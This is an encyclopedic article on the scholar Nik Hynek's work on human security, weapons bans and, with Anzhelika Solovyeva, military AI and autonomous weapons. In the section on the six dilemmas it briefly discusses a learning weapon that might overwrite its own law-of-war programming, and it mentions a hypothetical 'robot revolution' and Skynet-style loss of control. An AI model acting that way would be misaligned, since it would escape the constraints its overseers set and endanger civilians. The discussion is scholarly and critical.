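# Nik Hynek: from human security and weapons bans to military artificial intelligence

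## Education, university posts and research on human security and weapons bans

Nik Hynek (born 1977), who also publishes as Nikola Hynek, is a Czech social scientist and a professor in the Department of Security Studies at Charles University in Prague. His early research covered landmines and the non-governmental organizations (NGOs) that campaigned to outlaw them. That work also led him to artificial intelligence. By 2018, when he published a general theory of how states come to ban or regulate weapons, a coalition of NGOs was pressing for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Several groups in the coalition had worked on the landmine ban and hoped to repeat it. Hynek was well placed to study whether they could, because he had spent about a decade researching why the landmine ban came about.

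### Education and posts

Hynek studied political science, international relations, geography, biology and psychology at Masaryk University in Brno, the University of Plymouth and the University of Bradford, according to the programme for the *AI* conference that his own research group, Periculum, held in Prague in 2019. His author profile in the Czech military journal Vojenské rozhledy gives January 2007 as the end of his doctoral studies. But his Bradford thesis, *Human Security Assemblages*, is dated 2010 on its title page, and in the acknowledgments he mentions interviews in Japan in the autumn of that year, so the later date is almost certainly right.

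While working on the thesis, he held two visiting posts that bear on his later work. His host at the London School of Economics in 2007–08 was the sociologist Nikolas Rose, known for developing Michel Foucault's ideas about how governments shape people's conduct. His host at Columbia University in 2008–09 was Robert Jervis, who had written an influential article on security regimes in 1982. Hynek also spent time at Carleton University in Ottawa, Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto, the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the Australian National University.

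His main job in those years was at Prague's Institute of International Relations, where he founded and ran a centre for security research. Shortly before his 2012 book came out, the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, his host institute at Columbia, listed him as the Prague institute's research leader. He also taught at Metropolitan University Prague and Charles University during this time. According to an undated C4SS profile, he had spent more than 15 years at the two universities.

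Hynek received his habilitation in the theory of politics, the Central European qualification for an associate professorship, from Comenius University in Bratislava. Periculum's programme omits the year, but the author's note to Hynek and Smetana's *Global Nuclear Disarmament* (2016) already lists him as an associate professor. His full professorship is in a different field, political and cultural geography. The University of Ostrava's register of professorships shows that the procedure began on 11 January 2018 and ended with his appointment on 23 May 2019.

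The same register places him in the Department of Security Studies at Charles University, and the university's staff page still lists him there, without a starting date. The university's list of centres of excellence for 2018 to 2023 names him as coordinator of "Human-Machine Nexus and Its Implications for International Order", and the author's note to Hynek and Solovyeva's 2022 book on military AI describes him as the centre's leader. Neither source gives dates for his leadership separate from the funding period.

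### Human security in Canada and Japan

Human security makes the safety of individual people, rather than of states, the aim of security policy. A minister who thinks this way worries about farmers losing legs to landmines as well as about foreign armies crossing the border. Supporters saw this as a real change in world politics after the Cold War. As evidence, they could cite the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and the use of child soldiers, and the creation of the International Criminal Court.

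Hynek was never much impressed by human security. In the introduction to his thesis, he reviews other scholars' doubts. They had argued that states still provided the security, so the shift to individuals was smaller than it looked, that the concept was too vague, and that international institutions had absorbed it and were using it to remake poorer societies along Western liberal lines. He adds, from his own earlier articles, that human security relied heavily on political interests and government money, and that its promoters used it to repair a "branding deficit".

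Hynek asked why Canada and Japan, the two governments most closely associated with human security, meant quite different things by it. He argued that each country's foreign policy on human security grew out of how the state dealt with charities and voluntary groups at home. Canada had moved to what he calls an advanced liberal model of government, in which the state governs partly through outside organizations, while Japan had kept a system of "bureaucratic authoritarianism", in which officials hold on to control. Hynek thought the usual explanation, which contrasted Canadian idealism with something distinctively Japanese, relied on stereotypes of both countries.

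Hynek called the result an "assemblage", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, meaning a loose collection of ideas, agencies, budgets and habits that may not fit together. He described the Canadian landmine campaign as "rhizomatic" because it spread sideways through many actors, like the roots of a grass. He compared Japan's handling of applications to the United Nations Trust Fund for Human Security to a tree, with branches running from one trunk. He also followed Canada's version of human security after the landmine treaty, into the war in Afghanistan and counter-terrorism at home, which was far from what its admirers had expected.

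Hynek published the thesis as a book, *Human Security as Statecraft* (2012), with the same eight chapter titles. In the same year he published the Japanese part of the argument in the journal *Security Dialogue*. He compared Japan's aid work in Afghanistan with its refugee policy, using the concept of "domopolitics", or governing a country as though it were a household. Japan paid to make Afghans safer in Afghanistan but largely kept them out of Japan, a contrast Hynek summarized in a thesis heading, "Building Their Homes, Denying Their Entrance". In the article, he also traced how Japanese officials built up legal and administrative control over NGOs at home and then extended it to the groups that carried out human security projects abroad.

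Hynek and David Chandler, a professor of international relations at the University of Westminster, edited *Critical Perspectives on Human Security*, a collection that extended the criticism beyond these two countries. In the thesis, Hynek cites the collection for the claim that Western governments and institutions had used human security to make other societies fit liberal norms.

Hynek's comparison rests on interviews with officials from foreign ministries and aid agencies and with NGO staff, conducted in Canada in 2006 and 2007 and in Japan in 2008 and 2010. These are a decent basis for a claim about how governments and NGOs dealt with each other, but most of the officials wanted to stay anonymous, which makes the details hard to check. Showing that a policy served the state also doesn't show that it failed the people it was supposed to protect. Hynek doesn't always keep the two claims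 apart, but he knew the difference. In his acknowledgments he thanks the NGO staff he interviewed and adds that they "saved or bettered lives of many people".

### From regime theory to kinds of power

By the mid-2010s Hynek wanted a way to compare landmines with other cases. In 2016 he and Michal Smetana had edited their volume on nuclear disarmament, which covered strategy, politics and regional disputes. Nuclear weapons are hard to compare with mines because a taboo on nuclear use coexists with large arsenals and open doctrines of deterrence. A theory that covered both would have to explain why moral pressure leads to a ban on mines but to something much weaker for nuclear weapons.

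Scholars normally use the concept of a regime here. Stephen Krasner's standard definition, from 1982, describes a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in some area of international relations. A security regime covers a security issue, such as a type of weapon, which it can regulate or prohibit outright. In *Regime Theory as IR Theory* (2017), Hynek reviewed forty years of work on regimes and was dissatisfied with most of it.

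Hynek starts with the rationalist theories of the 1980s, which hold that states cooperate even though no world government can force them to, because a regime reduces uncertainty and makes agreements easier to reach. He takes some of his objections from other scholars. Susan Strange had complained that such theories left out hidden agendas and the grievances of the underprivileged. James Keeley had applied Krasner's definition of a regime to the Mongol and Athenian empires. It fitted them quite well, which suggests that the definition alone doesn't distinguish a cooperative order from an imposed one. Rationalists also said little about domestic politics, which had been the subject of almost all of Hynek's work on Canada and Japan.

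Cognitivist theories, which became prominent around 1990, gave ideas a larger role. They held that scientists and other experts could change what governments believed their interests to be, and that governments could learn new habits from regimes. Hynek thinks this was an improvement, but objects that cognitivists still treated knowledge and identity as more variables to add to the model and excluded more radical work as unscientific.

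He has the most sympathy for that radical work. He considers Richard Price's studies of chemical weapons and Nina Tannenwald's of nuclear weapons its best examples. Both scholars asked how some weapons came to seem unthinkable while others passed as legitimate deterrents. Neither found the answer in calculations of national interest, which give a government that wants to win wars no obvious reason to regard gas as worse than high explosive.

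Hynek sees value in each approach and lists the questions it is suited to, including rationalist ones about whether great powers wanted the regime and whether anyone can verify compliance. But he rejects the habit of choosing one "ism" and forcing every case into it, especially when most of the theory developed around trade and the environment. According to its publicity, his 2020 book with Anzhelika Solovyeva, a colleague at Charles University, "completely abandons" conventional regime analysis, which goes further than the 2017 article does.

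His replacement is the power-analytical approach, set out in *Theorizing International Security Regimes* (2018), the lead article of a special issue of *International Politics*. It begins by redescribing the regime, which Krasner defined in terms of converging expectations, as three sets of things through which power operates: normative discourses (what people say is acceptable), political structures, and agencies. The structures may be anarchies, with nobody in charge; hierarchies; or "heterarchies", which have several rankings at once, so an actor can be high in one and low in another.

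Hynek then names four kinds of power at work: productive, structural, institutional and compulsory. The names match those in a well-known scheme that Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall published in 2005. In that scheme, compulsory power is one actor's direct control of another by threats or force. Institutional power is indirect and works through rules and organizations, as when a voting procedure lets one state block a decision. Structural power lies in actors' positions relative to each other, which give them unequal abilities and shape how they see their interests. Productive power, the most diffuse kind, works through language and knowledge and creates the categories that people use when they argue, such as "inhumane weapon" or "legitimate defence".

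Finally, Hynek considers the effects of a regime. He argues that it distributes political and economic privileges, sets actors in relations that they can later reverse, and builds or moves what he calls "walls of legal obligations". Because actors can reverse these relations, he does not assume that a ban is permanent once won.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Humanitarian disarmament means efforts to ban or limit a weapon because of the harm it does to people. *Ending Civilian Suffering*, a legal study from a Harvard programme, dates the movement to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and treats the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 states adopted in 2008, as proof that the first treaty was not an isolated success. Hynek and Solovyeva trace the movement further back in *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament* (2020). They give the nineteenth century a chapter and present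 the two modern bans as the "resurfacing" of something older.

In a rough account based on the four kinds of power, productive power came first, because armies had long regarded mines as ordinary and rather dull defensive weapons. Campaigners changed how people saw them. In a teaching unit on the subject, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium recalls the phrase "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion" and the figure of one person killed every 20 minutes. Once people saw mines this way, generals who defended their use to protect flanks also had to answer for the children they killed.

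Institutional power explains the timing. The existing forum, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, worked by consensus, so any state that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. In 1996 its members tightened restrictions on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside that forum, where opponents could not veto it, and they had a treaty within about a year. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions a decade later.

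Hynek's earlier research is most useful on structural power. As early as 2007, in *Humanitarian Arms Control, Symbiotic Functionalism and the Concept of Middlepowerhood*, he said he was writing out of dissatisfaction with celebratory accounts that presented the landmine ban as a victory of global civil society over states. In the thesis, he shows that money for Canadian landmine programmes moved from the defence ministry to the development agency. NGOs needed that money and the access that came with it, while Canada, a middling military power, gained a leading role in world politics with little military commitment. The campaign makes little sense as a contest between the two sides, though neither was exactly using the other.

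Compulsory power played the smallest role in the two bans, since nobody could make the United States, Russia or China join, and they have stayed outside both treaties. In a chapter on the bans, Hynek (2018) therefore looks beyond the legal texts to examine how universal and robust the bans are, and whether states that never joined observe the norm anyway.

The cluster munitions treaty also shows that whoever defines a banned weapon decides which arsenals are considered shameful and which are considered merely modern. Its definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy enough, aims at a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Such a weapon scatters explosives over an area but is not legally a cluster munition.

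Other scholars see the same events more favourably. Denise Garcia, writing in *International Affairs*, defines humanitarian security regimes as ones "driven by altruistic imperatives". Margarita Petrova makes a more developed argument that NGOs moved questions about the use of force from commanders and arms control diplomats into public debate, and made human beings the object of security. Hynek disputes this emancipatory reading at length in a Czech article on NGOs and the liberal order, *Nevládní organizace v oblasti lidské bezpečnosti na pozadí (neo)liberálního řádu*.

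Petrova and Hynek disagree mainly about what should count as emancipation, and less about the facts than it seems. Petrova accepts that the campaigns did not fundamentally challenge the laws of war, and Hynek's account of funding and state interest is compatible with NGOs having widened the debate. Petrova is right if emancipation means that more people get a say over weapons, but Hynek has the stronger argument, at least for Canada, if it means that NGOs acted independently of state power.

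Later events have weakened the celebratory view. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention. This fits Hynek's insistence that regimes are reversible, but it fits equally well with a traditional realist explanation, in which frightened states want their weapons back. That points to a weakness in the method. The four kinds of power cover almost anything that can happen in politics, so one can always use them to describe an outcome afterwards, but they don't on their own predict which weapon states will ban next.

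### The paradox of success

The small arms research comes closer to a prediction. Rifles and pistols kill far more people than mines do, and campaigners wanted to treat them similarly. In *The Paradox of Success* (2022), Solovyeva and Hynek examine the two agreements campaigners got instead, the UN Programme of Action of 2001 and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. The first is a political document on illicit small arms. The second is legally binding and requires governments to weigh the risk of serious human rights abuses before they approve an export.

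Human rights had gone from a marginal concern in arms control to the centre of a treaty. This looked like a triumph for human rights, but the arms industry also gained stronger political and legal protection. A treaty that defines which sales are wrong also implies that the rest are acceptable, so a manufacturer whose exports pass the test can now cite international law in its defence. The Mine Ban Treaty gave mine producers no such protection, because it left them no lawful customers among its members.

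Solovyeva and Hynek cautiously conclude that stigmatization (making a weapon so morally unacceptable that states feel pressure to give it up) may not work for weapons that are commercially important, widely circulated and frequently used. They suggest that a less ambitious treaty built around human rights may be the better model for such weapons. Their conclusion is based on one class of weapons, but it makes the power-analytical approach testable. If the approach is right, a weapon that armies widely use and companies profitably sell should be very hard to ban the way landmines were banned.

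## The move to military AI with Anzhelika Solovyeva, 2018 to 2022

Hynek's theory of how states ban weapons was hard to apply to autonomous weapons because campaigners wanted to outlaw them before armies had them. Nobody could count victims, as they could with landmines, or sales, as they could with rifles. Hynek had to establish what the weapon was and what people were arguing about before he could ask what kinds of power were involved. He began this work in 2018 with Anzhelika Solovyeva, his co-author on most of his work on military AI.

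Solovyeva was then a doctoral candidate at Charles University and later became a lecturer in strategic studies in Hynek's department. Hynek supervised her thesis, *The Construction of Warfare Technology in Russian Military Thinking*, which she defended on 19 September 2022. She used Russian archives and interviews with experts to ask whether Russia has its own cultural approach to military technology. Her book *Technology in Russian Strategic Culture* (2024) covers the same 150 years as the thesis through three cases: nineteenth-century breech-loading rifles, Soviet nuclear weapons and post-Soviet precision-guided weapons. She and Hynek also wrote a chapter on Russian images of robots, published in 2023.

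### Six dilemmas about "killer robots"

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both define an autonomous weapon broadly, as anything that selects and attacks targets by itself. Solovyeva and Hynek (2018), in *Going Beyond the "Killer Robots" Debate*, wanted a narrower definition. For them, a true autonomous weapon system (AWS) is fully autonomous, meaning that it works without human control or supervision in open and changing surroundings and decides for itself whom to target and when to fire. Armed forces could use it to attack as well as to defend. It also relies on AI, possibly including software that keeps learning.

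This rules out the armed robots of the time. A Predator drone has a remote pilot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can track and fire at incoming missiles on its own, but it is purely defensive. The hardest case is the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun with a mode in which it treats any person in the demilitarized zone as a target. Solovyeva and Hynek exclude it because it works only in a tightly structured space that people may not enter. Having excluded these systems, they could repeat James Walsh's 2015 statement that fully autonomous armed robots "do not yet exist".

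The narrow definition makes it clearer what the argument is about, but weapons that fall outside it could still kill many people. Hynek and Solovyeva exclude existing systems partly because humans still decide when and where to deploy them and can step in to stop them. An army could say the same of a drone that hunts for vehicles by itself for an hour, as long as an officer chose the area and could switch it off.

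The 2018 premise probably no longer holds on the American definition. It may still hold on Solovyeva and Hynek's, but only because their definition is so demanding. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds for these weapons, and Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* reports that they cause casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, as Ukraine's deputy prime minister, saying "We strive for full autonomy", but finds no fully autonomous battlefield yet.

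Nobody else has settled how to define autonomous weapons either. Bareis and Bächle complain in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by the term. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is a new attempt to write definitions that serve particular purposes.

The rest of the 2018 article surveys the debate, with almost 400 footnotes. Solovyeva and Hynek compare opposing claims rather than opposing authors, and group the claims under six dilemmas. A disagreement about people underlies all six. Opponents of the weapons argue that killing requires human reason and compassion, so handing it to a machine is wrong in itself, and that the harms would outweigh the benefits. Supporters reply that humans behave so badly in war that a well-programmed machine might do better.

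The first dilemma is whether anyone can predict what an autonomous weapon will do. A programmer who writes fixed rules has to foresee the situations in which the weapon will apply them, but war produces situations that nobody foresaw. One problem is relevance, because a computer has no general way to pick out the relevant facts. A soldier sees at once that a man with a rifle is also waving a white flag, and that the flag matters more. Another problem is representation, because the weapon acts on a model of its surroundings, and dust, noise, bad light or an explosion can make the model wrong. A weapon with rigid software may then follow its instructions exactly and still do something horrible.

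The obvious remedy is software that learns. Such a weapon could change its own rules during operation to cope with situations its makers never imagined, but they couldn't confidently predict what it would learn. It might even overwrite the parts of its program that contain the laws of war. This is a dilemma because making the weapon less brittle also makes it harder to predict. Solovyeva and Hynek extend the argument to superintelligent machines and a "robot revolution". The argument is weaker there, since a weapon could surprise its owners without being close to superintelligent.

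Other sources of unpredictability are more mundane. Teams write programs with millions of lines of code that no single member fully knows, and hackers can exploit the bugs. The machine decides in nanoseconds, while a person needs at least hundreds of milliseconds, so a supervisor may intervene too late. When two hostile systems meet, neither side knows the other's software, so nobody can predict how the systems will interact.

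Solovyeva and Hynek also collect two kinds of reply to critics of autonomous weapons. One is that the critics hold these weapons to a standard that nothing else in war meets. Weapons have malfunctioned since the catapult, militants have hacked Predator drones, and frightened or exhausted soldiers are unpredictable too. The other is that no machine is really independent. Programmers made the weapon's apparent choices in advance, and it operates under orders, within a chain of command.

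The point about programmers answers the question of responsibility much better than the question of prediction, because a programmer can be responsible for behaviour that no one foresaw. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues more usefully that unreliability should limit how, when and where armed forces use these weapons, but doesn't support a blanket conclusion about all of them. The article also rejects direct comparisons between the reliability of machines and humans at a given task, which weakens the argument about frightened soldiers.

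The choice between fixed rules and learning in the field also looks dated. Developers now usually train an AI model on large amounts of data and freeze it before release, so it neither follows hand-written rules nor learns in battle. Testers can examine the same model that soldiers will use, but they still can't work out how it will behave by reading the code.

Two of the other dilemmas concern killing that no person carries out. Opponents fear the loss of mercy, judgement and the ability to refuse an illegal order. They also fear that the enemy becomes an object that meets criteria someone far away wrote months earlier. Others reply that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear and revenge, which a machine doesn't feel. They add that much of modern war is already impersonal killing at a distance, and that the victims are no better off for having a human at the other end.

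A less familiar dilemma concerns soldiers who fight alongside machines. A robot may cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars, so commanders may risk soldiers' lives to recover a broken one. Soldiers may also take that risk unasked because they see the robot as a comrade. A robot with cameras could damage trust within a squad whose members know it is recording them, although the same cameras are listed as an advantage under another dilemma because they might discourage war crimes. Supporters answer that robots would take over dull, dirty and dangerous jobs and spare soldiers injury and trauma.

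Under strategy, opponents warn of arms races, of cheap weapons that spread to terrorists, and of machines that start a war by accident. They also warn that governments will go to war more readily if none of their soldiers die. Supporters accept that last prediction but count it as a benefit, because a democracy that needs to use force will meet less resistance from its own public. Setting the arguments side by side works very well here, because it shows that the two camps agree on this effect and disagree on whether voters ought to hold governments back from war.

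The last dilemma is legal. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. Opponents doubt that software can make those judgements. They also ask whom a court would punish when it fails, since the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander and the government, among others, could be held responsible. Inspection is difficult too, because an army could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Supporters reply that a human always launches the weapon and so bears responsibility, and that lawyers should judge each weapon separately.

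Solovyeva and Hynek say they take no side in the debate, and they don't recommend for or against a ban. But they are not entirely neutral. In four of the six dilemmas, the reply to the critics opens with a heading about "biased framing", a phrase they never apply to the case for the weapons, and their conclusion criticizes people who fantasize about killer robots and borrow from Hollywood. A bigger weakness is that they don't weigh the arguments. They list a robot uprising alongside a software bug and give little help in judging which should worry a defence ministry. They discussed some of the same issues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)*, an entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Global Security Studies*.

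### Power for and against a ban

Hynek and Solovyeva turned to regulation in *Operations of power in autonomous weapon systems* (2021), which applies Hynek's power-analytical approach to these weapons. Their starting point is that no global regime banned the weapons, and that both efforts to create one and resistance to those efforts had intensified.

*In Corporate We Trust* (Vincent, 2023), a master's thesis at Central European University, uses the article as a starting point for a study of civilian technology firms. Vincent explains that Hynek and Solovyeva examine states, international organizations and civil society through the four kinds of power, and treat productive power as the place where "everything starts". This makes sense because the weapon was still largely in the future, so campaigners had no photographs of victims and depended on persuading people that a machine should not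 take a human life.

The other kinds of power were less useful to campaigners. The main UN talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as the failed landmine talks had, so institutional power again favoured the opponents of a treaty. Technology firms might have been strong allies, because people regard them as the experts, but Hynek and Solovyeva found that American firms took inconsistent and even hypocritical positions, and they doubted that Russian and Chinese firms could act outside state limits. None of this made a quick ban likely, but Hynek and Solovyeva wrote of an "emerging regulatory framework", so they can't have thought the effort hopeless.

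Vincent discusses a rival account that gives reason to doubt that everything starts with language. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that armed forces develop their own standards of what is appropriate, such as speed and efficiency, while they build and use weapons. Those standards can settle what is acceptable before the public debate about ethics has finished. Nuclear weapons partly fit this account. In Nina Tannenwald's history, which Vincent also cites, the Eisenhower government deliberately presented atomic weapons as ordinary while adding more of them to its forces.

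The war in Ukraine fits Bode and Huelss's account better, since soldiers there are finding out what autonomous weapons are good for while diplomats still discuss whether to allow them. Hynek and Solovyeva could answer that presenting a weapon as ordinary is itself productive power. That's true, but it means generals have as much of this power as campaigners do, so we can no longer use the concept to predict which side will win.

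Vincent's own objection is that Hynek and Solovyeva paid more attention to technology firms' ethical positions than to what the firms could do, and so underrated them. Many of the big firms can make a profit without military contracts. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its employees objected. If firms refused such work together, they could stop or at least slow the development of an autonomous weapon. They also have productive power, because many people think they are more competent than governments. But Vincent concedes that rivals usually bid for whatever one firm gives up, and that Google later took a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract.

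A more recent dispute went much as that concession suggests. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts how the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over ethical limits on military use, while its competitor OpenAI made a deal. Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, warned of "a race to the bottom" once one company is willing to cross such lines. OpenAI's national security chief defended the deal by saying that it confined the company's models to the cloud, whereas an autonomous weapon has to run its software locally. That restriction is real, but it binds only one supplier. So far, Hynek and Solovyeva's doubts about corporate independence have held up better than Vincent's hopes.

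### AI as a revolution in military affairs

Hynek and Solovyeva brought this research together in *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its publisher, Routledge, dates to 2023. In the first half they ask whether AI amounts to a revolution in military affairs. In the second they return to the dilemmas and the analysis of power, and add a chapter on the campaign for a ban.

In Patrick Morgan's account from 2000, which Vincent uses, a military revolution requires changes in organization and a new strategic approach to the use of force, as well as new technology. In 2018 Solovyeva and Hynek wrote, without much argument, that a robotic revolution was "currently underway", the next after gunpowder and nuclear bombs. They were more careful in their later book, where they described a "complex, non-linear interplay between evolutionary and revolutionary dynamics".

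The change goes with a new description of the weapons as "multi-layered composite systems". In a drone that searches for tanks, for example, the airframe, camera and explosive charge are gradual improvements on a long history of earlier equipment, but the software that picks the target may be quite new. Whether the drone counts as revolutionary then depends on which layer one looks at and on what happens when the layers are combined.

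This idea is more useful than the argument about revolutions because it helps explain why autonomous weapons are hard to regulate. A landmine is a single object that a government can count and destroy, but a drone in a composite weapon might be legal with one program and illegal with another. This is the same inspection problem as in 2018. Many of the parts also have civilian uses. Vincent cites Maaike Verbruggen's finding that civilian industry often supplies the military with components and materials rather than complete systems, so a ban on whole weapons would miss much of the supply chain.

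Other scholars are less sure that there is a revolution. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, whom Vincent also discusses, think that attention to speed, range and precision exaggerates the effect of autonomous weapons. In their view, new technologies tend to transform war when they make it less expensive or politically easier to wage, and they leave open whether autonomous weapons will do so. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, the core argument of Anthony King's *AI, Automation, and War* is that armed forces use AI mainly to augment human judgement, not to replace it.

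King's argument is compatible with a revolution, because AI that sorts intelligence for a headquarters could change organization and strategy without firing a shot. But it does count against focusing on fully autonomous weapons, which take up the whole second half of Hynek and Solovyeva's book. On King's evidence, the larger change may be happening among staff officers.

The longest chapter of the first half compares the United States, Russia and China, and Solovyeva's knowledge of Russian military thinking was clearly useful there. Hynek and Solovyeva contrast the great powers' growing military budgets and research programmes with the networks of campaigners and scientists who want a ban. The American part of such a comparison has quickly become outdated. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a rapid shift from multilateral leadership under President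 Biden, who put regulating defence AI ahead of integrating it, to a more isolationist position under President Trump. Competition with China is common to both approaches. The study also covers France, Britain and India, and a comparison of only three countries is no longer complete.

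## The argument about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and events since 2023

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and launched publicly the following April. Ten years later it united almost two hundred NGOs and had the backing of thousands of experts and more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates, but no treaty banned or even regulated autonomous weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) tried to explain why in *When stigmatization does not work*, published in the journal *AI & Society*. They had already given the campaign a chapter in their 2022 book, and the article sets out their case at length.

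The failure is puzzling because similar methods had worked before. Solovyeva and Hynek write that campaigners won treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers in much less than a decade each. This slightly understates the time for lasers. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, date the Swedish and Swiss decision to pursue a laser ban to 1986, nine years before states adopted one.

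Solovyeva and Hynek argue that stigmatization suits simple weapons that do obvious harm. Autonomous weapons are perhaps the most complex category anyone has tried to ban. Campaigners have to simplify them to alarm people, and opponents can then easily dismiss the simplified version.

### The spectrum of autonomy

Solovyeva and Hynek sort weapons along two dimensions. The first is the weapon's role in the "kill chain", the sequence of detecting, tracking and attacking a target. Some weapons only assist a person who makes the key decisions, some attack objects by themselves, and some can attack people by themselves. The second dimension is whether the weapon is scripted or uses AI. A scripted weapon follows a plan its makers fixed in advance, either as a computer program or just a mechanism, while a weapon with AI finds patterns in what its sensors detect and may adjust its behaviour with experience.

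| Role in the kill chain | Scripted | Using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assists a human who decides | Predator drone | Reaper drone with AI object recognition |
| Attacks objects by itself | Harpy drone, Patriot missile defence | Bylina, a Russian electronic warfare system |
| Attacks people by itself | Landmine, SGR-A1 sentry gun | Kargu-2 drone (disputed) |

A landmine kills without an operator, but its script is purely mechanical, and it explodes when someone steps on it. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, can circle for hours until it detects a radar signal, then dive at the source. People choose the area and set the parameters beforehand. The SGR-A1, the Korean sentry gun that Solovyeva and Hynek had already excluded in 2018, also follows a script.

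The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is the doubtful case. A UN panel reported in 2021 that weapons of this kind in Libya "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to an operator, and newspapers wrote that one had hunted down a person in March 2020. The manufacturer says that a human stays in control of attacks. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that it is hard to verify afterwards which mode a drone was in. They add that companies have reasons to lie, either understating a drone's autonomy to avoid moral criticism or overstating it to sell drones.

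Only the bottom right cell of the table contains autonomous weapon systems in Solovyeva and Hynek's sense. The scheme usefully separates military AI from weapons that attack by themselves, which people often confuse. Most military AI doesn't attack anyone by itself, and landmines did so long before AI. But both boundaries are questionable. The Harpy counts as "non-lethal" because its intended target is a radar, though radars often have crews. By the same reasoning, a drone that used AI to find and destroy tanks by itself would fall outside the definition even if it killed their crews.

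The distinction between scripts and AI is also a problem for their argument. Solovyeva and Hynek agree with another scholar that the line between "automated" and "autonomous" is artificial here, because even a clever machine's behaviour comes from its developers, and they put "decides" in quotation marks for that reason. Yet they distinguish landmines from autonomous weapons by whether the weapon follows a script.

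### Securitization and over-securitization

Securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat that calls for emergency measures. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars led by Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. In their theory, someone with authority declares an emergency, and securitization succeeds if the audience accepts that ordinary politics is no longer enough. These scholars did not think anyone could objectively measure whether the threat was real.

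Solovyeva and Hynek add the idea of over-securitization, in which actors, deliberately or not, make a problem appear more urgent and important than an expert debate would suggest. They name two mechanisms, hybridization and grafting. In hybridization, a campaign's message spreads across so many kinds of actors that its claims become inconsistent. In grafting, actors attach a new cause to established norms, fears or images. Both help a campaign get attention but can make it harder to say precisely what the threat is.

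The definition needs a benchmark, and the expert debate is an awkward one because many of the people who raised the alarm were AI and robotics researchers. Solovyeva and Hynek reply that experts who join a campaign become biased, emphasizing some facts and omitting others, a version of what Hynek and Chandler had earlier called "scientific policy advocacy". Some surely do, but if joining the campaign disqualifies an expert, the remaining experts will look calmer than the campaign, which makes the theory very hard to disprove.

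### Conflicting messages

Hybridization begins when the audience starts to spread the message itself. By the time Solovyeva and Hynek wrote, 4,502 researchers had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Leaders of more than a hundred AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk of Tesla and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, signed another in 2017. From 2018, 247 organizations and 3,253 individuals pledged not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. Ninety health professionals signed their own letter. Even governments that didn't necessarily support a ban spread the message, as when the Czech Republic warned in 2014 of a serious threat to civilians.

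With this many speakers, according to Solovyeva and Hynek, the campaign lost control of its message. They found contradictions on three basic points:

- Human Rights Watch defined killer robots as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which could include a system that only shoots down missiles. Amnesty International specified human targets.
- The Dutch peace organization PAX wrote that killer robots "do not yet exist", while a group called Stop Autonomous Weapons wrote that weapons able to select and kill people by themselves "are already here".
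- Some supporters assumed that the weapons must contain AI, but a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross stated that they need not.

These examples are less damaging than they look. The statements about whether the weapons exist span several years when the answer may have been changing, and the Kargu-2 reports appeared in the middle of that period. One of the texts that assume AI dates from 2007, five years before the campaign formed. Solovyeva and Hynek also say that they selected their texts to illustrate the argument, and they looked specifically for contradictions. A similar search through the landmine campaign's texts would probably find some too.

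They partly anticipate this objection. They concede that earlier campaigns also had many voices, but argue that this did less harm because people could easily agree on what the weapon was. That's a reasonable reply, but it means that the weapon's complexity explains much more than hybridization does.

### The Terminator and other borrowed fears

The term "grafting" comes from Richard Price, who used it to show how campaigners attached the case against landmines to the existing taboo on chemical weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek extend it to popular culture. Newspapers illustrated articles about autonomous weapons with humanoid robots from *The Terminator*, a film in which a computer program, Skynet, becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. *Forbes* captioned one such image "the reality of the rise of autonomous weapons systems".

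The campaign didn't want the comparison with the Terminator. At its launch in 2013, the roboticist Noel Sharkey said that killer robots were not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, tried to persuade journalists to stop using the Terminator picture and said he had "failed miserably". So this part of the argument is mostly about the press, although the campaign chose the words "killer robots" and probably expected such pictures.

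Campaigners and their allies themselves also linked autonomous weapons to the fear of losing control of AI, to racial and gender bias in algorithms, to blinding lasers and to weapons of mass destruction. *Slaughterbots*, a widely shared 2017 video, showed swarms of small drones as a means of mass killing. Solovyeva and Hynek think the precedents fit badly, because blinding lasers had one specific and horrible effect, whereas an autonomous weapon might do more or less harm than a soldier would, depending on how well it works.

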